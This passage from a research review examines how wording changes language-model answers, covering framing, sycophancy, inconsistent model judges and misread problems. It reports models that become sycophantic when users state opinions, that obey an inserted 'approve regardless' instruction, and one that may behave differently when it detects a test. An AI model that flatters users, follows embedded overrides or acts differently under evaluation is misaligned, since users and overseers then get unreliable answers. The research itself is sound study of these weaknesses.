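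A probability can be reworded without changing the facts it states. "90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die" are equivalent if every patient either survives or dies. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) used complementary probabilities like these in requests for high-stakes advice, and compared the effect of wording with the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. Chandramouli and Gernand report that the wording changed the category of recommendation in about a third of matched sets across seven models. Most of those changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals.

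Counting final choices can also miss an effect. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text. On the original gain and loss problem, Jev chose the certain option in 100% of gain-worded responses and 97% of loss-worded ones, which looks like near immunity. Yet loss wording raised the probability it gave the gamble by 34 points on average. Its reported confidence for two options is

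confidence = 2 × (probability of the chosen option) − 1

so a fall in confidence from about 90% to about 20% means that the probability of the certain option fell from about 95% to about 60%. The choice stayed the same because 60% is still more than half.

On an adapted version of the problem, loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points instead of raising it. Both shifts would affect software that acts on Jev's probabilities. The reversal also makes it hard to say that Jev shares the human bias, even weakly.

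### "More" and "less"

In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) looked for framing effects in arithmetic, where there is one right answer, unlike in a choice between a safe option and a gamble. They wrote 300 problems comparing two people. In one, Person A cleans for 8 hours on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday, while Person B does the same with Wednesday and Saturday swapped. Both total 28 hours. The model has to say whether Person B's total is less than, more than or equal to Person A's.

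The researchers then added a sentence before or after the main question. It could be a second question ("Did Person A spend more...") or a hint ("Person A often spends more..."), with "more", "less" or "equal" as the cue word. With neutral prompts and the two positions, that made 14 variants for each problem. For each answer y, they calculated

directional error = (times the model wrongly answered y) / (problems where y was wrong)

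These are the results for two of the six models when they had to reply in one word and the hint came last:

| Hint | GPT-4o-mini, wrongly "more" | GPT-4o-mini, wrongly "less" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrongly "more" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrongly "less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 27.1% | 45.5% | 12.2% |
| With "more" | 95.8% | 3.9% | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| With "less" | 0.5% | 98.3% | 58.2% | 19.9% |

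GPT-4o-mini followed the hint almost completely, but a hint containing "more" made Claude 3.7 Sonnet much less likely to wrongly answer "more" and much more likely to wrongly answer "less". The Claude figures don't fit Shafiei and colleagues' own conclusion that a cue word reliably pulls answers towards itself.

This may be because the hint describes Person A and the answer describes Person B. If Person A often spends more, Person B presumably spends less. On this reading, GPT-4o-mini repeated the word, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet used what the sentence implied. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these behaviors.

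The variants also change more than the wording. A hint adds a claim about someone's habits, which is new information even though the arithmetic makes it irrelevant. The added question about Person A reverses the comparison in the answer key, so a model that answered it correctly could be marked wrong.

How the models answer without a hint also matters. GPT-4o-mini, when given no hint, answered "more" on over two-thirds of the problems where that was wrong. Each problem takes several steps of arithmetic, which the model couldn't write down in a one-word reply, so it may have had little besides the hint to base its answer on.

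Step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal. When the models could explain their reasoning freely before answering, most directional errors fell below 30%, though the cue words still had a smaller effect. Asking for the reasoning and the answer in JSON, a structured format that software can read, worked less well. Many of the calculations in those replies were correct, but a model might work out that Person B spent more, write that "Person A spends less", and then answer "less".

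### Opposite questions for a model judge

Developers often use one language model to grade or screen another's output. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 such judges about each item twice, once in a positive form ("Is this response toxic?") and once in a negative form ("Is this response non-toxic?"). A judge that gives the same answer to both questions is inconsistent. The 3,300 items covered toxicity, truthfulness, grammar, and whether a reply gave real help with a prohibited goal.

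The smallest models contradicted themselves more often than random guessing would, which is about 50% of the time. Averaged across the four tasks, Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on 66.3% of items and Qwen 2.5 3B on 59.5%. The rate was 23.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 7.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 7.6% for GPT-4o. Larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with only 5.7% for the 7B version.

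Whether the two questions are true opposites depends on the task. A sentence is normally either grammatically correct or not, but an answer can be partly truthful, and a mildly rude comment might strike a reader as neither toxic nor entirely non-toxic. For prohibited goals, the judges had to decide whether a reply had "provided" concrete guidance or "avoided" it. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a user asks for a phishing email and the reply is a fake security warning telling staff to change their passwords. The judge answered yes to both questions, first on the grounds that the email would trick people, and then on the grounds that it contained no method for capturing their passwords. Both statements are defensible, and the contradiction comes from what the judge counted as guidance.

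The average contradiction rate was lowest for grammar (17.0%) and highest for prohibited goals (25.5%), as one would expect if loosely matched questions caused some of the contradictions. But loose matching can't explain most of them, because the same question pairs produced rates of 6% in some models and 60% in others.

### Voting for yourself or for the group

Some of the largest shifts come from a voting problem in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), in which everyone must choose A or B. In the first prompt, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of all voters choose B. The second prompt describes the outcomes by how the group votes. If more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone lives.

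Claude models chose B in 3 of 40 responses to the first prompt and 39 of 40 responses to the second. The share choosing B rose from 11% to 100% for Llama models and from 2% to 67% for GPT models. It changed least for Grok models, from 35% to 53%. Wang and Zhang ran each model only five times per prompt and pooled the results by family. The totals match their list of models for only one of the eight families, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the shift is far too large to be explained by sampling chance.

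It is less clear that the prompts are equivalent. Wang and Zhang include a table showing that each choice leads to the same fate in both versions, but the table fills in things the prompts leave out:

- Only the first prompt states that choosing A is always safe. A reader of the second has to work that out.
- Only the second states that everyone survives if B wins.
- If exactly half choose B, the first prompt implies that they live. The second covers only majorities, so it doesn't settle the case.

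A deeper problem with using a vote to test wording is that the best choice depends on what the other voters will do, and they have presumably read the same prompt. If the second wording makes B sound like the natural choice, more people will choose it, and B becomes safer for everyone. A careful reasoner could therefore vote differently on the two prompts. The result shows that wording can change how models vote here, but some of that change may be sensible.

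### Stereotypes in positive and negative wording

Fairness tests usually ask each question in one form. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) added opposite forms to two such tests and also used BBQ, which already has both. They ran the tests on eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

A BBQ item gives a short scene and asks about the people in it. Suppose a young man and an old man are standing at a ticket machine. The negative question would ask who was confused by it, and the positive question who understood it. The scene doesn't say, so the correct answer to both is "Unknown". The bias score is above zero when a model's answers lean towards the stereotype and below zero when they lean against it. The framing disparity is

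disparity = bias under positive wording − bias under negative wording

On questions about disability, Llama-3.2-3B had a bias score of −13.3 under positive wording and 28.1 under negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. Someone using only the positive questions would have concluded that the model leaned slightly against the stereotype. Across the models, bias was on average about twice as large under negative wording.

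A second test, built on the DoNotAnswer collection, showed the opposite. All eight models gave harmful replies more often when requests were worded positively. Llama-3.2-3B did so for 8.8% of positively worded requests and 3.5% of negatively worded ones. Lim and colleagues suggest that a stereotype is harder to recognise when it sounds like praise. In the third test, which asks for yes-or-no decisions about people, Gemma-3-12B favoured non-binary people over men under positive wording and the reverse under negative wording.

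The pairs vary in how well they match. The two BBQ questions are opposites that share a correct answer, which is enough for the test to work. The paper's opening example is weaker. It treats "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two forms of one stereotype, but a person can be both rational and emotional, so accepting one claim and rejecting the other isn't a contradiction.

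Lim and colleagues also tried to remove the disparity. In their method, the model answers, rewrites the question in the opposite form, writes itself a guideline for answering both forms fairly, and then revises its answer. This cut the disparity on BBQ by 92% on average, but the opposite wording may not account for most of the reduction. When Llama-3.1-8B only revised its answers, the size of its disparity on disability fell from 12.3 to 2.1, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. On gender, revision alone made the disparity larger, and only the versions with a guideline reduced it.

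### Emotional stories and fixed rules

In contrast to the shifts above, *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) reports a shift of almost exactly zero. Chun and Elkins asked eight models to apply written rules to loan applications, grade appeals and emergency patients. In one case, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage. The rules require 680, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version of the prompt adds a vivid account of hardship and danger at home. Another adds an irrelevant passage of the same length, such as a description of a botanical garden.

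The emotional story changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). More intense stories had no more effect than mild ones. When the researchers changed a fact that mattered, such as raising the credit score to 700, the decision changed correctly in 82.2% of cases, so the models weren't simply stuck on one answer. Most of the failures came from two grade appeals that depended on what counts as adequate documentation.

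The effect stayed negligible even after the researchers removed the original instructions about which material was inadmissible, and also after they mixed the story in with the facts of the case. A direct instruction had a much larger effect than a sad story. Seven of the eight models obeyed when the prompt told them to approve regardless.

Chun and Elkins compare their result with effects on human judgement that are about a hundred times larger, but those figures come from other experiments, which didn't give people these same cases. Their result also isn't a framing effect in the strict sense, since the story adds to the request rather than rewording it. The hints in the arithmetic problems were additions too, yet they had a huge effect. The two cases differ in how easily the model can reach the right answer. Comparing 672 with 680 takes one step, whereas the cleaning problem takes several,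 and the one-word format hides all of them.

The headline figure is also a net change, which can make answers look more stable than the measure used for the judges would. If a story turns ten refusals into approvals and ten approvals into refusals, the net change is zero. Chun and Elkins report that 2.9% of matched pairs had different decisions, split almost evenly between the two directions. They ran the models with some randomness, so many of those differences would probably have occurred even with identical prompts.

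### Is it the model or the scoring?

Some researchers doubt that models are as sensitive to prompts as earlier work suggested. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the variation comes from how researchers score the answers. They ran seven models on six tests, with 12 prompt templates that changed the instructions and format but not the question.

On multiple-choice tests, a common method is to ignore what the model would write and compare the probabilities it gives to each option. On open questions, the software often looks for an exact phrase. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong if a template leads the model to express it differently. Scored by probabilities on a science test called ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% accuracy depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read its written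 answers and compared them with the answer key, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, which isn't possible with so small a deviation across 12 templates. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates. The average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics test where the software could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two scoring methods gave similar results, which supports the argument.

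The objection is convincing for average accuracy on tests like these, but the same paper gives good evidence that wording affects answers to individual questions. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect on only 73% of the questions, so on the other 27%, the choice of template changed whether the model was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect on 52%.

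Rewording questions can change a model's answers without changing its average score, because the model may get different questions right under each wording. The average may be all that matters to someone comparing models, but a person asking a single question cares whether they get the right answer with their own wording.

Using a model as the judge is a risk because wording affects judges' decisions too. The risk is probably small here, since deciding whether an answer matches an answer key is easier than deciding whether a comment is toxic, and the human annotators largely agreed with the judge.

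The objection hardly applies to the gain and loss framing experiments, where the model only had to reply A or B and all 11,519 runs in the analysis produced a valid choice. It clearly applies to some of the JSON answers in *More or Less Wrong*, where the label was wrong even though the arithmetic was right. These are still real failures, because a user who saw only the label would have received the wrong answer, but the error was in reporting the result rather than calculating it.

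### What happens in reasoning models

The best evidence that reasoning training reduces these effects comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), a study in which 20 models and 360 people chose between pairs of gambles. A typical option was a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were largely insensitive to gain or loss wording and to the order of the options. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were highly sensitive to both, and more sensitive than people to gain or loss wording.

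Pairs of related open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning explains the difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while the version with that training behaved like the reasoning models. The choices of the leading reasoning models had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the higher expected payoff, compared with less than 0.5 for the leading conversational models.

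This result may be narrower than it sounds. Ge and colleagues measure consistency as

consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is how often the model picks a particular option. A model that picks the same option every time under both wordings scores zero. To score 1, it has to switch completely. That makes sense if the loss version turns each possible win into a loss of the same size. Someone who prefers a 70% chance of winning $100 to a certain $60 because it is worth more on average should prefer losing $60 for certain to a 70% chance of losing $100. If this is what the researchers did, the two versions have different outcomes, unlike saving 200 people out of 600 and losing 400.

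A model can also do well in this experiment by calculating, because one option in each pair has the higher expected payoff. Calculation doesn't settle the choice in the outbreak scenario, where the expected outcomes are equal. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models and switched off Gemini's reasoning step, so reasoning models might still respond to the mention of deaths when the expected outcomes are equal.

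Contradictions between answers to opposite questions have become less common but haven't disappeared. In the experiment with judges, the reasoning models o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 contradicted themselves on 7.6%, 5.7% and 5.8% of items. They were at most slightly better than GPT-4o, a strong conversational model that isn't a reasoning model, which contradicted itself on 7.6%. All the judges wrote out some reasoning before their verdicts, which may have narrowed the difference. GPT-5's rate was 2.1% for toxicity but 10.7% for prohibited goals, the task with the most loosely matched questions. Hwang and colleagues didn't report how often a judge changed its answer when asked the same question twice, so some of these contradictions could be ordinary variation between runs.

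Emotional stories already had little effect on the conversational models. Chun and Elkins also read DeepSeek-R1's traces. Whenever a prompt included an emotional story, the trace mentioned it and explicitly rejected it as a reason for the decision.

It is not yet clear whether reasoning models are less affected by the other kinds of wording. Shafiei and colleagues found that free-form reasoning greatly reduced the errors caused by "more" and "less". A reasoning model would probably make fewer of these errors, but they tested reasoning only through prompts that asked for step-by-step working. Wang and Zhang pooled reasoning and conversational models within each family, which hides any difference between them in the voting problem. The main fairness results come from small open models without reasoning training.

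## Can a model's own reading of a request create or remove a framing effect?

A model that rewords a request before answering can become less sensitive to the user's phrasing, at least when someone has told it how to reword the request. There is less evidence that a model's own reading can create a framing effect. Reasoning models sometimes misread a request unprompted and solve the wrong problem, but this differs from reframing because it changes the facts of the request rather than just what stands out.

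### Turning a statement into a question

The statement "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta" raises the same issue as the question "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?", but it also reveals what the user thinks. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to believe or want.

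They had GPT-5 write 40 yes/no questions without clear answers, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. Each question came with ten matching statements, which varied in three ways:

- **Certainty:** a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that ...") or a conviction ("I am convinced that ...").
- **Perspective:** for beliefs and convictions, "I" or "the user".
- **Direction:** the statement either affirmed the claim or denied it.

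GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded every reply from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement, for a total between 0 and 15.

Replies to questions scored close to zero. Dubois and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each type of prompt a coefficient. If two coefficients differ by d, the odds of scoring above any given level differ by a factor of e^d.

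| Prompt | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Question | −2.93 |
| Plain statement | −0.14 |
| Belief | 0.72 |
| Conviction | 0.82 |

When a user makes a plain statement instead of asking a question, the odds of a higher sycophancy score are about 16 times as high. Expressing the statement as a belief multiplies the odds by a further 2.4, and expressing it as a conviction rather than a belief multiplies them by only 1.1 more.

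These ratios describe a change from a low base, since the median score across the experiments was 1 out of 15. The paper also reports a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and statements. If that means 24% of the scale, the gap would be 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with such a low median.

The researchers then tried to remove the effect by rewording the statements. In the one-step version, the model had to restate the user's statement as a question and then answer it. In the two-step version, a separate model wrote the question and passed it on. For comparison, the model repeated the statement unchanged and then responded, with or without an instruction to avoid sycophancy.

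| Treatment of the statement | Coefficient | Odds of a higher score, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated unchanged | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Repeated unchanged, with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turned into a question by the same model | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Turned into a question by a separate model | −0.55 | 0.19 |

The model restated the request in all three single-model versions, so restatement alone can't explain the differences between them. Exact repetition left the most sycophancy, and changing the form of the repetition reduced it more than a direct instruction did. Using a separate model reduced it further, probably because the answering model never received the user's opinion. In the one-step version, the original statement was still in the prompt.

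Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut the odds of a higher score by about a fifth, while the instruction not to be sycophantic halved them on the same prompts.

Some of the improvement may come from the measure itself. A reply can't agree too readily with an opinion nobody has expressed, so graders have less to mark down when the prompt is a question. The statement also contains information that the question lacks, so the difference isn't strictly a framing effect. For example, someone who volunteers an opinion about pasta may want a conversation rather than a balanced assessment.

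A lower score also does not mean a more accurate answer. The questions had no agreed answers, and Dubois and colleagues leave factual accuracy for later work. The two graders differed by 1.44 on the coefficient scale, more than the 0.97 improvement from one-step rewording, although the analysis adjusts for which model did the grading.

The rewordings weren't always neutral either. "Shorter hospital stays after major surgery do not lead to better overall recovery" lost its "not" when it became a question, which is a reasonable way to remove the user's slant. But another statement became "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?", which still hints at the expected answer.

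*Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's shorter account of the same research, advises developers to add the rewording instruction and users to ask questions instead of stating beliefs. It also notes that the tests covered only single exchanges with artificial prompts.

In these experiments the researchers decided how the model should recast the request, as Lim and colleagues did in theirs on fairness.

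### Connections that the prompt never stated

Models can also change a request without being told to, by misreading it. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, studied this with graph colouring. The prompt lists some points and the connections between them, and the model has to say whether a few colours are enough to colour the points so that no two connected points match. In a second version, the points are people at a party who don't want to wear the same colour shirt as their friends.

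Researchers tested six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 500 colouring problems with eight points and four colours. Most errors were claims that a solvable problem was impossible. The reasoning traces, and the explanations given by some models with hidden traces, contained connections that weren't in the prompt. Each extra connection rules out some colourings, so an invented one can make a solvable problem look impossible.

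They then checked how many of the wrong "impossible" answers would have been right if the invented connections had existed. The count was 33 of 39 for DeepSeek-R1 on the version with points and 15 of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview on the version with friends. But it was only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at its low reasoning setting, so most of that model's errors either had another cause or involved invented connections that the search missed.

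A trace may not reflect what produced the answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that needed only the answers. The models had most often invented a connection between the last two points, 6 and 7, or the last two friends, George and Heather, so the researchers built 400 solvable problems that lacked this connection and would become impossible with it. Almost all the models made more errors on these than on 400 other solvable problems with the same numbers of connections.

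This is good evidence that the misreading causes errors, but the models could also be failing because these problems are harder. Adding the connection between points 6 and 7 makes a solvable problem impossible only if every solution gives those points the same colour, and such problems may have fewer solutions than usual. The researchers could have tested this by renumbering the points so that the critical connection fell between 0 and 1. The problem would be just as hard, but the connection the models most often invent would usually leave it solvable.

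Another of their results makes the alternative less likely for two of the models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Among problems with the same number of connections, both made fewer errors on those that were harder to colour one point at a time.

### Answering the familiar problem

A model can also misread a request by leaving something out. Suppose a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water drifts downstream for 8 hours on a 3 km/h current and then returns under its own power. It drifts 24 km and travels back at 12 km/h against the current, so the return takes 2 hours.

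OpenAI's o1 gave 12 hours as its answer. It had calculated the outward trip at 18 km/h, as if the boat were sailing, like the boat in the usual textbook problem. The summary of its trace gave 8 hours for the trip from A to B and didn't mention drifting.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents this example and a test of 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese. Annotators collected familiar puzzles and changed a phrase or so in each so that it needed a completely different solution.

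| Model | Familiar version | Altered version | Altered version, with an instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

The models may have taken the change for a typing error and corrected it. The last column shows how they did when told that the problem contained no mistakes and that they should follow its literal wording. This instruction helped o1 noticeably, but most of the gap remained.

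Some altered problems may also be harder because they are unusual. Thirty-two have no solution, and o1 recognised this only 13.8% of the time. Without those problems, it would still score only about 34% on the altered versions. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores don't show how often current models make such mistakes.

Yan and colleagues found a similar drop with images, many of which came from famous optical illusions. On these, o1's score fell from 90.2% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 63.2% to 38.2%. The OpenAI models were more likely to name the illusion an image came from. Yan and colleagues suggest that summarising a problem in this way can lose the detail that matters, though comparing a few models can't establish that.

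### Misreading and emphasis

In the earlier example of the 9:40 train and the 25-minute walk, a model that restated the walk as 15 minutes would recommend leaving at 9:25. Its subtraction would be right, but the walking time would be wrong. Anyone could find the mistake by comparing the restatement with the request.

A model that reads the same request as a question about risk and answers 9:05 has kept all the facts. Nothing in the request shows that this emphasis is wrong, so a researcher can't detect it by looking for errors. The models that invented connections or left out the word "drifting" did misread their problems, because they solved problems with different facts from the ones they were given.

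Omissions make the boundary less clear. Every short restatement leaves something out, which changes only the emphasis unless the missing detail would change the answer.

The altered puzzles also show something close to the reverse of a framing effect, because the models often gave the old answer even though the facts had changed. The same habit could produce a framing effect if a model gave a stock answer to a familiar wording but worked the answer out when the same facts were worded in an unfamiliar way.

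### A game the model recognised

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) comes close to testing this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each choose to cooperate or defect. They serve one year each if both cooperate and three years each if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. The paper's version runs for many rounds, which makes cooperation more attractive.

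Ong swapped the consequences of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, so that "defect" did what "cooperate" normally does. A player who follows the rules given in the prompt should swap choices too. One prompt named the game, while another left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". A neutral prompt replaced the actions with X and Y and the prison sentences with lost dollars.

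Two models played each version 20 times. The table gives the share of first moves that followed the swap:

| Model | Game named | Name removed | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | 0% | 15% | 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, without reasoning | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Under the usual rules, the models chose the corresponding action in at most 25% of runs. So neither model responded to the swap at all when the prompt named the game. Their reasoning mentioned tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that starts by cooperating. The neutral prompt also changed years into dollars, but the structure of the game was the same, so this is at least close to a framing effect.

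GPT-4o worked out which game it was playing even with the name removed. It followed the swap in 7 runs with reasoning and 14 without. Ong suggests that reasoning might strengthen the model's assumptions, although with 20 runs per version, some of the difference could be chance. Reasoning helped GPT-4o when the wording was neutral.

In one trace, GPT-4o called the game a version of the prisoner's dilemma. It then gave the correct swapped prison sentences for when both players made the same choice, but used the ordinary ones for when they chose differently. Ong concludes that this mistake led the model to cooperate.

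The prison terms GPT-4o wrote down don't support that conclusion. A defector would serve no time instead of three years if the other player cooperated, and one year instead of five if the other player defected. Mutual defection was also better than mutual cooperation. A player who believed those figures should have defected, so it seems more likely that the model followed the familiar strategy and made little use of the terms it had just listed.

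Recognising the game doesn't always lead to the wrong choice. Under neutral wording, GPT-4o identified Y as the cooperative action and chose it because it led to the smallest loss.

### Naming the experiment

Naming a task can also produce the textbook framing effect. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B the disease problem and an invented problem with the same structure. Some prompts presented the choice as a routine task, and others stated which psychology experiment it came from. As in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, the measure is the share of certain choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, here written as a proportion:

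| Problem | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 0.020 | 0.619 |
| Invented problem | 0.019 | 0.787 |

When the prompt named the experiment, the model chose the certain option for the disease problem in 99.4% of answers under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording. Bose considers several explanations:

- The model may have memorised the published results. That predicts a larger effect on the disease problem, but the effect was larger on the invented one.
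- It may have learned more generally what a framing experiment is expected to show, and produced that pattern.
- It may behave differently when it has signs that someone is testing it.
- The label may work as an instruction, because naming a framing experiment suggests that the wording ought to matter.

The comparison is evidence against simple memorisation, though it uses only one problem of each kind. Mislabelling a problem could help separate the other explanations. For example, researchers could call the disease problem an anchoring experiment and see whether the model follows the label or the task itself. Bose proposes this test but didn't run it.

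The near-zero effect without the name is also less informative than it looks because the model chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings, which left little room for a difference. When Bose also described the model as skeptical and independent-minded, it chose the certain option only about half the time, but the effect on the unnamed disease problem was still only 0.037. This suggests that the lack of room wasn't the whole explanation, although the description could have changed how the model responded to wording.

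The researcher supplied the label, so the experiment doesn't show the model creating the effect through its own reading. The disease problem is famous enough that gpt-oss-120B could have recognised it without the label. If it did, recognition alone wasn't enough to produce the effect. Counting how many of its traces mention the experiment would help show whether the model recognised it.

Other models respond to the wording without the label, as all six did in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment. A label also doesn't affect every model. In a different experiment, Bose tested whether models would repeat a wrong answer that everyone else in a group had given. Naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's rate of repeating the answer from 0% to 83.3% on the textbook version but barely changed the rates of two Llama models.

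### Suggestions inside the question

A question can suggest a reading without naming an experiment or stating the user's opinion. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on cases from law, medicine and finance. In one case, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to file against. The correct category is "courts", but a question might suggest "consumer" instead.

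On multiple-choice questions, the nine models scored 55–62% with neutral wording, 70–90% when the wording favoured the right answer, and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. Seven did worse with misleading wording than with neutral wording, and the other two did slightly better.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to models reasoning from a false presupposition in the question. The models would then be adopting the user's reading, but the experiment couldn't show this directly. They could write at most 16 tokens, too few to explain how they understood the question. A tendency to pick any option the question mentions could produce similar scores.

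The paper also reports that a misleading premise did little harm when the question itself was neutral. In that condition the models scored 67–85%, higher than with no premise at all. This is odd, but in the paper's worked example the question with the misleading premise still names the correct category, which may explain the high scores.

These results suggest a limit to turning statements into questions. "Is Beethoven the greatest composer in classical music?" removes the user's opinion but still suggests Beethoven as the answer. "Who is the greatest composer in classical music?" would remove that suggestion too, but it is a different request.

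### From a spontaneous reframing to a changed answer

A model's own reading creates a framing effect only if the model recasts the request without being told to, does so differently under different wordings, and changes its answer as a result. The available evidence covers these steps separately. GPT-4o recognised a game that the prompt hadn't named, but the experiment didn't isolate how this affected its choice. Turning statements into questions changed how sycophantic the replies were, but the researchers had asked for the rewording. Reminders to look back at the question corrected some failed traces, and badly matched rewrites lowered accuracy, but the researchers introduced these changes too.

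Graph colouring is the most complete case, because models misread the prompt on their own and the misreading appears to have caused wrong answers. However, the models invented facts rather than changing the emphasis. None of these studies tests the whole chain.

A researcher could test this with a reasoning model whose trace can be edited. The model would answer the question about the 9:40 train several hundred times. Some traces might open by treating the question as subtraction, and others by treating it as a question about risk. The researcher would then start many new runs of the same request with each opening and compare the recommended departure times.

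If one opening regularly led to 9:15 and another to 9:05, the openings must have caused the difference, because the request was the same every time. But the cause might be something other than the reframing, since an opening about risk might also be longer or already mention a time. The researcher would need to swap only the sentence that says what kind of question it is, and compare the effect with that of swapping in a paraphrase that keeps the original emphasis.

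A further step would connect the openings to a framing effect. The researcher would give the model the gain and loss wordings of the disease problem, collect openings from both, and combine each wording with each set of openings. Let p(G, l) be the share of certain choices when the prompt has the gain wording and the opening comes from a run with the loss wording. Then

p(G, g) − p(L, l) = [p(G, g) − p(G, l)] + [p(G, l) − p(L, l)]

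The left side is the ordinary framing effect. On the right, the first bracket is the part due to the opening, and the second is the part that remains when the opening stays the same. If the shares p(G, g), p(G, l) and p(L, l) were 90%, 50% and 30%, the opening would account for 40 of the 60 percentage points. The researcher should also measure p(L, g), the opposite swap, because an opening may matter more under one wording than the other.

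Many openings would probably just copy the user's words, so transplanting one such as "400 people will die" would mostly repeat the wording effect in another place. The informative openings recast the problem, for instance as a calculation of expected deaths or a choice about how much risk to take. If such openings were equally common under both wordings and had the same influence under each, they couldn't explain the framing effect, even if they strongly changed individual answers. If transplanting them made no difference, the model might still have recast the request in its activations without writing it down.

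## What explains a framing effect once it has been seen?

Researchers can often show which feature of a prompt changed a model's answer, but they know much less about how that feature works inside the model. The model's own explanation often doesn't mention the feature. Researchers look for explanations in three ways: varying the wording further, examining and changing the model's activations, and reading what the model writes about its decision.

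### When a label looks like a moral preference

In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto later gave language models the same kind of choice and calculated their preferences, such as sparing humans over pets. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced his results for Llama 2 7B almost exactly, then changed details that should not matter. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the preference. Swapping the two labels also made a clear difference.

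Oh and Demberg also found that the original scenarios did not distribute people's characteristics evenly between the labels. Suppose a model picks "Case 1" 60% of the time regardless of its content, and Case 1 spares the younger group in 70% of scenarios. The model will spare the younger group in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of scenarios, which looks like a slight preference for the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, several apparent preferences disappeared in some models, whose choices then looked random.

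The models' values can't fully explain the first results, which came partly from a habit of choosing a label. The models did much better in scenarios without a moral conflict, even when the prompt changed.

### Separating "yes" from its position and its meaning

Models sometimes answer "yes" both when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it, or "no" to both. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tests whether models favor the word itself, its position in the list of possible answers, or the verdict it expresses. Huang varied these separately across 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using about 1.35 million calls.

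Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses an action when "yes" means endorsing it ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability when "no" does ("Do you oppose?"). Then

bias = p₊ − p₋

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time and "yes" to "Do you oppose?" 70% of the time. It endorses the action 90% of the time under the first question and only 30% under the second, so its bias is 0.6 and its stance is 0.2.

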